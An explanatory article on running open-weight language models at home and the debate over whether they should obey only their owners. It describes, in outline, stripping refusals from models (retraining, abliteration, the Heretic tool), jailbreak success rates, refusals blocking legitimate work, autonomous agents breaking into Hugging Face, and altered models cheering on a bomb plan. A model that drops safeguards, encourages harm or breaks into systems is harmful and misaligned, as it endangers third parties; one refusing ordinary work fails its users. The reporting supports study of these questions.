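# Owner Sovereignty: Should an AI Model Run on Your Own Computer Obey Only You?

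## Running an AI model on your own computer

Owner sovereignty is the view that an AI model on a private computer should do what the computer's owner asks, without limits set by the organisation that trained it. The view is common among people who run such models at home. It mainly concerns language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, which take in text and reply with text. Most people use these models as a hosted service, typing into an app while the model runs on a company's servers. The company decides what the model may answer, keeps records and can close the user's account. A local model is a complete copy on the user's own disk and works without an internet connection. Whom that copy should obey depends partly on what exactly the owner has.

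### Weights and open release

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To answer a prompt, the computer converts the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training produces the weights by adjusting them slightly, many times, until the model's predictions come close to the training text.

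An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download, run and alter. A closed model's weights stay private, and users can reach it only through the developer's interface. Open-weight models are often not fully open source, because developers keep back the training data and code needed to rebuild them. Developers also attach licences, some much looser than others. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute policy paper that argues for more American releases, counts permissive licences (Apache 2.0 or MIT) on 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters and 29% of American ones. A licence is a legal condition, and nothing in the downloaded file enforces it.

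Not everyone who uses an open-weight model owns the computer it runs on. Firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run these models on their own servers and sell access, which leaves their customers in much the same position as users of a closed model.

### Fitting a model into home hardware

To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory, so size determines which models a person can run at home. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Hobbyists and developers then make smaller copies by rounding these numbers to fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model needs one byte per parameter at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model*, which describes how a developer compressed a model of that size to about 4.5 GiB and ran it on the 2013 games console.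 Rounding reduces quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, puts the loss at 1 to 3 points for ordinary 4-bit copies, on an index where the best laptop models then scored in the forties.

Many newer models also use a design called a mixture of experts, in which the computer uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. The computer must still store the whole model, but it reads far less of it for each token, so a laptop can run it at a tolerable speed.

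The best-known free programs for running a model are llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, which load the weights and provide a place to type. Fedora Magazine's *Run your first local AI model on Fedora with Ollama* shows a beginner how to do this on an office ThinkPad with 32 GB of memory and no separate graphics card. Two short commands install and start Ollama, and a third downloads a model and sends it a question. The answers were nonsense at first because the software had sent the work to the laptop's built-in graphics chip. With no company to turn to, the author fixed this by forcing the work back onto the main processor.

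The largest open-weight models need more memory than most home computers have. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 377 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The programmer Simon Willison reported in November 2025 that another developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a model of that size on 25 GB of memory, though slowly.

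| Model | Parameters | Size of the files | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 7 billion | 4.7 GB | Office laptop, 32 GB of memory | Fedora Magazine |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | Laptop with 128 GB, most of it left free | *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 80.8 GB | Laptop with 128 GB | *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 658 GB | Two desktops with 512 GB each | Willison |

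### Where refusals come from

Training happens in stages. The first and longest teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data.

To turn the model into an assistant, the developer trains it further on example conversations in which a helpful assistant replies. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some of the examples are requests that the developer wants the model to decline, such as help with a weapon, and there the preferred answer is a refusal. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic, and the file contains no separate list of forbidden subjects that a user could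 delete. The tendency to refuse is spread through the weights, so every copy of the model has it. Someone who downloads the model and makes one of those requests will get a refusal even when the computer is offline.

Some models refuse harmful requests much more reliably than others. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, tried common jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its refusals. According to the Manhattan Institute, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under these jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally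 refused a task, and the testers asked again a few times. The computer picks each token partly by chance, so a model that is likely to refuse a request will not refuse it every time.

Hosted services also add safeguards outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers check prompts and answers and block some of them. Staff and software monitor use for signs of abuse, and the company bans accounts. These safeguards run on the company's servers and are not in the weights, so they do not come with a download. AISI likewise says that such measures require control over access to the model, and that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer apply them to everyone. An owner can install a filter at home but can also remove it. The model's own refusals remain, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse them easily, and a trade in uncensored models has grown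 as a result.

### The system prompt, and who outranks whom

Most assistants receive a block of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before a conversation starts. It may give the model a name, a tone, or a list of subjects to keep to. A bank that builds a help desk on a hosted model will use it to tell the model to discuss only the bank's accounts. Customers usually don't see it.

Hosted services usually rank the parties. The developer comes first, and its limits apply regardless of what the others write. The business customer, here the bank, comes second and can narrow or adjust the model's behaviour within those limits. The user comes last and can ask for anything the other two have left open. Developers train their models to follow this order when instructions conflict, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such an order for their own models.

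A system prompt is text that the software places ahead of the user's message, with markers that show where it begins and ends. The model has learned in training to give this text more weight, but no technical mechanism forces the model to obey it.

On a private computer, the owner writes the system prompt in a settings box or a small text file, or leaves it blank. The owner usually types the messages too, and so acts as both customer and user. No one fills the developer's role, so the developer's only remaining influence is what training put into the weights. The dispute over owner sovereignty is about whether that influence should be there.

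### What the developer can no longer do

Once someone downloads a model, the developer cannot monitor how they use it, take it back, or make them install a newer version. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can fix it for every user of a hosted service within days, but copies that people have already downloaded remain vulnerable. AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

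The same facts also attract users. According to AISI, they can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and build on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Hugging Face benefited from running its own model after an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out actions as well as answering) broke into its systems in July 2026. Investigators later traced the attack to agents from OpenAI. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff asked leading hosted models for help in analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards had no good way of telling the staff from the attackers. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

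Running a model on your own computer gives you only partial privacy. Ollama generates replies without sending prompts to a cloud service, but another program that the owner connects to the model can still pass data on, and a model with internet access leaves traces on other people's machines.

### How capable the models are

How much all this matters depends on what a person can actually do with a downloaded model, and the answer has been changing quickly.

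Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the strongest open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of repeated recalculations of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch says the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

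Governments worry most about the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on a set of 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. This puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying this figure to other abilities, and declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. CAISI reached a compatible view, that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly behind the strongest closed American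 models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index, according to its *Open-weight models* page. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the later number doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

GLM-5.2 is far too big for a laptop, so these figures describe what a company, university or government can run on its own servers. People at home need a smaller model, and the closest comparable finding for them is older. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests.

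Small models have improved a great deal since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score among models that fit on a 128 GB laptop rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The investor Tomasz Tunguz later noted that Qwen3.8-27B, a laptop-sized model, scored 52, one point above GLM-5.2, a model roughly 28 times its size. However, Tunguz points out that small models have memorised less and must reason their way to more of their answers, and a composite score can hide what they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now uses version 5.0.1 of the index, which has a different set of tests, so none of these scores can be compared with current ones.

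Users' own reports are more modest. In *Running local models is good now*, the developer Vicki Boykis says that a Gemma 4 model on her own machine handles multi-step coding work at about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the leading hosted models, though this is her impression and she gives no measurements. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has about 20 GB of weights and needs a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that in the company's own demonstration the model built a working flight simulator in a few minutes on a laptop with no internet connection. The company's test scores have not yet been independently confirmed.

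## What owner sovereignty claims

The fullest statements of owner sovereignty come from people who make uncensored models, which are open-weight models altered, or trained from the start, to refuse little or nothing. They explain their reasons in blog posts, interviews, technical reports and model cards (the description pages published with models). All of them object to a developer deciding for everyone what a model will refuse, but their reasons differ, and some ask for much more than others.

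### Eric Hartford's four reasons

The programmer Eric Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of uncensored models. In *Uncensored Models*, he explains that many early open-weight assistants learned from example answers generated with ChatGPT and so picked up its refusals. He thinks ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law and leans liberal and progressive, though he reports no measurements. He then gives four reasons why models without these inherited limits should exist.

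His first argument is that there are many cultures. He writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that even if one set of values were correct, nothing suggests it would be OpenAI's.

His second reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, some adults enjoy erotic role-play, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He reproduces a refusal from the training data of WizardLM, one of the models he altered. The prompt set a puzzle in which a spy hides the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. The sample answer refused on the ground that it could not assist with espionage.

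His third argument is ownership. He writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster, car, lighter and knife all do what he wants, and he sees no reason why an AI program on his computer should decide whether to answer him.

He calls his fourth point composability. Anyone who wants to give a model their own rules needs to start with a model that doesn't already have someone else's.

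Only the third reason depends on who owns the computer. A novelist has the same complaint whether the model that refuses to edit a chapter is hosted or runs offline. The argument from many cultures can count against the owner. Suppose a church trains a model to follow its teaching and refuse requests that conflict with it, and a member downloads the model. Respect for many cultures supports the church's freedom to build in those refusals, but ownership supports the member's freedom to remove them. In the composability argument, an unrestricted model is a starting point, which the builder may well make stricter than ChatGPT. A reader could therefore accept the other three of Hartford's reasons and still reject owner sovereignty.

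### Models that take their values from the owner

Cognitive Computations' model card, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, describes a version of Dolphin that Hartford and others built from one of Meta's open-weight models. The makers describe Dolphin as "your tool, an extension of your will" and leave its alignment, meaning the values and limits it works under, to the owner. They pitch it partly to businesses and list four complaints about hosted models. Three concern privacy and the provider's control over system prompts and versions, and a business could resolve them by running any open-weight model on its own servers, even one that refuses some requests. Only the fourth, that the provider applies one set of values to every customer, calls for an uncensored model.

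The card also contains a sample system prompt that tells Dolphin to write code only in the programming language Go, even when the user requests something else. The sample user then asks for Python. If the model works as intended, the user gets Go, because Cognitive Computations promises control to "the system owner", who may not be the person typing. Owner sovereignty gives other users only the freedom the owner allows.

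The group now calls itself Quixi AI, and its published core values include "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the right to bear arms in the US Constitution. The Dolphin card also lists a gun among the things whose users are responsible for what they do with them.

Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, argues differently. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) call their model "neutrally-aligned". They removed refusals from its training examples and trained it to follow the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly, whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. They argue that a language model has very little power to act by itself and gains it from the systems people build around it, so guardrails belong in those systems. Putting guardrails inside the model, they argue, closes off lines of thought in advance, and for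 Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime".

Ownership of the computer is not part of this argument. The argument is also compatible with filters around the model, though an owner at home can run the model without them.

By 2025 Nous Research had moved closer to the language of ownership. *Hermes-4-14B*, the card for one of its next generation of models, describes the model as "aligned to you" and also as having "broadly neutral alignment". These descriptions are hard to combine, because a neutral model doesn't promote values of its own, while a model aligned to you has yours. The system prompt connects the two. Teknium and colleagues explain that Hermes 3 tries to adopt whatever worldview its system prompt describes.

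When staff at Nous Research gave the largest Hermes 3 model no system prompt and asked who it was, it played a frightened amnesiac in a room it did not recognise. Users later reproduced this in the smaller versions, though less often. Cognitive Computations advises owners to set a system prompt for its Dolphin models, which otherwise fall back on a default the owners may not want.

Following someone's instructions is also different from serving their values. Researchers use the term intent alignment for a system that tries to do what its principal, the person it acts for, actually wants. They call the person or set of values a system is meant to serve its alignment target, and under owner sovereignty, that target is the owner. However, a model that follows instructions to the letter can still fail its owner, for instance by deleting every copy of a photograph when the owner wanted to remove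 only the duplicates. Supporters promise both obedience and service to the owner's values, often in the same paragraph, without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

### Weidmann's tool and lens

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program released in November 2025 that automatically removes refusals from open-weight models. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, he compared AI to a search engine and said criminals use such models because of "what AI models are: namely, tools". He objected to guardrails because a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates an intellectual climate he did not want to work in. He also feared that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power.

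On 28 November 2026 Weidmann posted a farewell message on GitHub, closing the project and leaving its users to decide how to carry on. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, a Turkish news report, he predicted that AI would grow from a tool that makes work easier into a lens through which people see the world, and that control over one's own model would then become a matter of freedom of thought. Amar Ujala's *भोपाल* (2026), from an Indian daily, reports that he thought free expression was too narrow a description of what was at stake. The newspaper also reported his death in Bhopal, India, days after he posted the message.

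Comparing a model to a lens gives a stronger argument for owner sovereignty than comparing it to a search engine. If a model resembles a search engine, a refusal is a nuisance, and the user can look elsewhere. If people come to understand the world through their models, a company that trains a model to refuse influences what they think about. But freedom of thought also belongs to people who own no computer. Someone who can afford only a free hosted chatbot has as much interest in an undistorted view of the world as someone with a powerful desktop. Weidmann's later argument therefore applies to many people besides owners, and it would restrict what OpenAI may do on its own servers.

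### Three claims that supporters run together

Supporters often move between three claims as if they were one:

1. Owners may alter a model that runs on their own machine, including by removing its refusals.
2. Developers should release models without limits in the first place.
3. The model itself should do what its owner asks.

People can accept the claim about altering without accepting the others. On this view, Meta may train its models to refuse any request the company chooses, and anyone who downloads one may undo the training. Someone who holds this view might still think fully obedient models are a bad idea, just as people defend the right to publish books they wish nobody had written.

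A researcher might support only unrestricted release. Following Hartford's point about composability, they could want a model without limits as a starting point but hope that every assistant built from it has limits. They could also accept a licence that forbids altered copies, so that everyone studies the same file.

A model can also obey its owner even if the owner can't alter it and its weights were never released. For example, a company could sell a sealed device containing a model that does whatever the buyer asks but whose weights nobody can read or change.

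The makers of uncensored models rely on different claims. Hartford calls on the open-source community to build and publish these models but doesn't demand that OpenAI or Meta do so, and he thinks OpenAI's alignment is "pretty good" for general purposes. His position therefore combines the right to alter with obedience. Nous Research's view that guardrails don't belong inside models would apply to any developer, so it comes closest to a case for unrestricted release. Weidmann's program requires only the right to alter.

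Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. AISI's warning that nobody can recall published weights is a reason for developers to be careful about what they release, but it is much less relevant to how a model already on someone's computer should behave. Owner sovereignty in the strict sense is the claim about obedience, and people usually defend it with the argument from ownership.

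### The ownership argument, premise by premise

Hartford makes the argument in a few lines about toasters and knives, and ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output. Put together and spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. I own the machine on which the model runs.
2. Owners may direct their tools as they wish.
3. A model running on my machine is one of my tools.
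4. Responsibility for what a tool does falls on whoever uses it.
5. So the model should do what I ask, without limits set by its developer.

The first premise is usually true, but it concerns the machine and not the model. The weights are licensed from someone else, and owning a computer does not make a person the owner of every file on it. A supporter can reply that, whatever rights Meta or Alibaba has in the weights, the processor running them is in the user's house, uses the user's electricity and should work for the user. That is a good reply to a developer who wants to dictate how people use a downloaded model, but a weaker one to a developer who merely declines to train the model to do certain things.

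The second premise has two readings. It may mean that nobody should stop owners from using or changing their things, which many people would accept, at least where no one else gets hurt. Or it may mean that the thing ought to carry out every order, and the conclusion needs this stronger reading. A knife cuts whatever its owner wants because it cannot refuse, and no manufacturer had to decide that it should obey. The supporter's best response is that a trained refusal, unlike a blunt blade, is someone else's decision, made in advance, about what owners may do at home, and it works against them on their own equipment. Critics can answer that manufacturers build decisions into most products. The argument depends on the comparison with knives and other tools, and how far that comparison holds is a large question.

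Weidmann's search engine belongs to the third premise, as does Teknium and colleagues' claim that models have little power to act on their own. That claim was already questionable in 2024, since Hermes 3 itself could use other software to carry out tasks. It looks weaker for a model like Ajax, which the YouTuber PewDiePie built to run at home. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes Ajax as an always-on agent that browses the web and handles the owner's email and calendar.

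Models can also influence their users more directly than a search engine does, for example by praising their plans, which makes them unusual tools. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR about demonstrations in which some models with their refusals removed responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, WXXI News reports. He worried most about people with no other social contact. His evidence comes from demonstrations, not a study of actual users, so it does not show how often this happens.

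The fourth premise is meant to answer the objection about harm, since the developer has no need to prevent anything if the user is responsible for everything. Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with the output. Cognitive Computations goes further and calls the user the "creator and originator" of any content that Dolphin generates. On that wording, if the model invents a false accusation against a neighbour, the accusation is the user's statement, even if the user never asked for it and has shown it to no one.

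In either form, the premise supports the conclusion only if the user alone is responsible. But people often share responsibility, and a developer who could have foreseen a particular harm may be partly to blame even when the user is more to blame. This premise is also about whoever uses the tool, while the first two are about its owner, who may be someone else.

### Who counts as the owner

On a family computer, the owner and the user may well be different people. Suppose a mother pays for a desktop computer. Her husband sets it up, keeps the administrator's password and writes the system prompt. Their adult daughter downloads the model and accepts its licence. Their fifteen-year-old son uses it every evening, and a visiting friend types in one question.

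| Person | Reason to call them the owner | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mother, the buyer | The machine is her property | She may never have opened the program |
| Daughter, the licence holder | She has the developer's permission to use the weights | The licence gives her no rights over the computer |
| Father, the administrator | He decides how the model behaves | He neither bought the machine nor accepted the licence |
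| Son, the main user | He is responsible for most of what he asks it to do | He cannot change the settings |
| Guest | None, beyond responsibility for one question | Has no lasting connection to the machine |

The premises of the ownership argument point to different members of this household as the owner. The machine is the mother's property, and the son is mostly responsible for how it is used. In practice the father controls what the model does, because he writes the system prompt and can replace the model. A workable definition therefore has to identify the owner as the person or body that controls the machine and decides how the model on it is set up.

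This definition has some awkward results. If the father tells the model to avoid certain subjects, his son gets refusals just as he would from a hosted service, and he cannot appeal to owner sovereignty against them. Many parents will think this is right, but it fits badly with Weidmann's claim about freedom of thought, because the father now shapes how the boy sees the world. If the boy copies the file onto his own laptop, he becomes an owner with full authority at fifteen. A thief who steals the desktop also gains control of the model, though nobody thinks it ought to obey him. So an owner needs a right to control the model, and the argument must go back to property or family authority to establish that right.

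Guests pose a practical problem because the model receives text with no indication of who typed it, unless the administrator has set up separate accounts. Anyone who uses the owner's unlocked computer therefore gets whatever treatment the owner has arranged for himself.

Hartford's phrase "my computer" makes these difficulties easy to miss because it describes one adult who bought the machine, downloaded the model, set it up and does all the typing. The ownership argument is strongest in that case and weakens each time another person takes over one of those roles. A business that runs Dolphin for its customers has split the roles completely.

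Owner sovereignty is also different from "AI sovereignty", a term governments and companies use for a country's ability to build and run AI on its own infrastructure, under its own laws, without depending on foreign suppliers. Supporters of both ideas tend to like open-weight models, since no foreign company can switch off a downloaded copy. But a national policy of AI sovereignty puts the state in charge. A government could develop its own models and still deny its citizens owner sovereignty by training the models to refuse whatever its laws forbid and banning altered copies.

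### The exceptions supporters make

Few of the best-known supporters want every model to do everything for everyone. Hartford accepts that popular chatbots on easily accessed public websites should resist dangerous questions, and adds that refusals protect the company legally and politically. This is consistent with the ownership argument, because OpenAI owns its servers and so, on Hartford's principle, may decide what runs there. But his stated reason is that spreading instructions for bombs and methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal", and that concern also applies to instructions from a private computer, although it reaches fewer people than a public website. His argument for the home user relies on the difference between curiosity and intent.

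Nous Research built its exceptions into RefusalBench, a test of how often models refuse requests, described in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each answer was a refusal. Models score higher for refusing less, except in three categories where they score higher for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

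| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.60 |

Each score is an average of five runs. Hermes 4 405B started out as a version of Llama, so the gap between their scores suggests how far a model's willingness to answer can change with further training. The score for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shows that a downloadable model can refuse more often than a hosted one. Hermes 4 refused noticeably more often when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, so an owner can change how often it refuses by switching a setting that has nothing to do with values.

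The figures are limited evidence. Nous Research wrote the test and also made the top-scoring model, and a single competitor's model did all the judging. The score combines answers in 29 categories with refusals in three, so it cannot show how reliably Hermes 4 refuses in the three where Nous Research wants it to. Nor does the result support the company's claim that Hermes 4 is "conforming to your values", because the test counts refusals and does not measure anyone's values. Hermes 4 405B also fell well short of full marks.

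Two of the three exceptions protect other people, namely children and victims of trafficking. An owner's authority over a computer plausibly doesn't extend to harming them, so a supporter can accept these exceptions without giving up the principle. The exception for suicide and self-harm, however, may well protect the owner. A strict believer in owner sovereignty would have to say that an adult's questions about their own life are the adult's business. Nous Research evidently cares about the user's welfare as well as their instructions, and commercial developers also cite user welfare as one reason for their refusals.

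PewDiePie drew much the same line for Ajax. According to Tom's Hardware, he used Heretic to remove the refusals from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, but stopped at harm to other people or oneself. On his lawyer's advice, he says that Ajax is "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions". His example is nuclear weapons, though the article notes that the real limits are unclear. Anyone who downloads Ajax gets the limits PewDiePie chose, and is as free to remove them as he was to remove Alibaba's.

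## Uncensored models: who makes them and who uses them

PewDiePie is one of many people who have taken a company's open-weight model and published a version that refuses less. The two main methods are retraining the model on example conversations that contain no refusals and editing its weights directly to suppress refusal. Hobbyists call the second method abliteration. Some makers also merge an uncensored model with another model to combine their abilities. These methods can change more about a model than its refusals. None of them works on closed models such as Claude.

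Removing a model's safety training is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology.

### Counting the models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs published one of the largest counts of uncensored models. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for uncensoring models. This turned up 17,727 repositories (pages that usually hold the files of one model). GPT-5 rejected about 30% as false matches, leaving 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, and the rest were merged models and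 training datasets.

Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also has a law practice, had found 8,608 repositories on 1,303 accounts when he stopped collecting on 9 September 2025. His program searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored", then removed other kinds of AI, such as image generators. It counted text models by keyword alone, and the keywords included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so the total probably includes models whose refusals nobody had changed. An account called FreedomIntelligence appears among the biggest hosts in Sokhansanj's preprint, quite possibly because its name contains "freed".

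| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Up to 9 September 2025 |
| How models qualified | Keywords and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 | Keywords, then rules to remove other kinds of AI |
| Repositories | 12,360 | 8,608 |
| Originals counted separately from copies | Yes: 3,471 originals | No |
| Downloads | Not counted | 43.1 million |
| Tested how the models behave | No | Yes, 20 of them |

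The 8,608 and 3,471 figures are therefore not directly comparable, because Sokhansanj counted an original and each of its copies separately. A closer match for the 8,608 is 12,360, which covers six more months but leaves out 2023.

Searching by name also misses altered models whose names don't indicate the change. Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call finding these models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them. According to 10a Labs, they started with a small dataset, mapped the connections between models and applied machine learning to the map, identifying 11,000 uncensored models. All three totals are around ten thousand, while Hugging Face hosted over two million models in September 2025.

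### Producers and repackagers

A newly altered model is often too large for a home computer, or in a format that beginners can't easily open. Repackagers make compressed copies that run in programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 repackagers of uncensored models on Hugging Face, and only 24% of producers also repackaged. Most producers (61%) had published a single uncensored model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of all repackaged copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 of them and takes requests from the public. It was also the biggest host in the survey by Sokhansanj, who found that five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads he could track.

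Repackagers don't necessarily share the views of Hartford or Weidmann. The third-largest repackager is a student developer in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only a small share of them uncensored.

Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, but some have far more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 models published by one account, huihui-ai. The copies are on separate accounts, and some are in Ollama's library, so most remain when a website deletes an original.

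Both studies found that models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, which can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, are especially common. People most often alter Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. According to 10a Labs, Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024, 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and a little under half since then. 10a Labs attributes this to availability, as Qwen is very widely used.

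### What Heretic changed

Before November 2025, altering a model took some knowledge of how it worked internally. Weidmann's Heretic reduced the job to one command. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. About 49% of people who used Heretic made only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining.

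Heretic probably did not cause the whole increase. It accounted for a little over half of new originals after its release, but the remainder, about 155 a month, was still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, because 21% of all originals in the dataset give no sign of the method used. The earlier average also includes the quiet months of early 2024. Sokhansanj saw the release rate climb through the second half of that year, so output just before Heretic was probably already higher than 89 a month.

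Weidmann claimed much larger numbers. In May 2026 he told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and that others had downloaded them 13 million times. The Irish Times carried the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. At the rates 10a Labs measured, people would have made only about 800 original Heretic models by early March. Rapid growth that spring could explain some of the difference, and Weidmann may have included repackaged copies. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

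When Weidmann archived Heretic on 28 November 2026, it had more than 43,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark or recommend them. According to DonanımHaber, a version released earlier that month had added options for reducing repetition and excessive praise, so Heretic was becoming a tool for adjusting a model's manner as well as its refusals. An archived project can no longer change, but anyone may still download the code or continue it under another name. Future models may well require changes to the program, which someone else would have to write.

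### How much the altered models will answer

Uncensored models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 prompts that a cautious model should decline, such as requests for phishing scripts or election disinformation. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from practically zero to more than 75%, one of the sharpest changes, while compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped content changed least.

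Individual models vary a good deal around the averages. In Sokhansanj's preprint, one altered Llama model complied with 35% of requests, while an unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 41%. An owner who downloads a model labelled "abliterated" may still get many refusals.

The results also depend on which model judges the answers. The preprint used a fairly small open-weight model as judge and reported averages of 74.1% and 18.8%. For the published version, Sokhansanj marked 300 answers by hand and compared his verdicts with those of several possible judges. On whether the model had complied, GPT-5's verdicts matched his in 99.7% of cases, the preprint judge's in 89%, and a Llama model's in 68.3%. He then used GPT-5 for all the final figures.

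The DeepSeek R1 model drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. Some count as unsafe because of the EU's AI Act, and others because of Chinese regulations, including rules on social stability. Hartford's argument about many cultures applies to these prompts. A European who wants a Chinese model to discuss Taiwan freely is trying to escape the Chinese government's limits, and many people who worry about uncensored models would sympathise.

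### What people build

10a Labs also searched GitHub to find out how people use uncensored models. It collected 44,705 candidate projects and narrowed them to 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default.

Hartford's Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, where a programmer can add it to a project with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% tell users to download from Hugging Face directly. Convenience seems to matter more than the number of models on offer. People published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. Heretic greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, but the available figures don't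 show that it increased their use.

General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%, and many are little more than a chat window in front of an uncensored model. Another 16% process documents. One reason to use an uncensored model for this may be that a refusal could interrupt a batch of police reports or medical notes.

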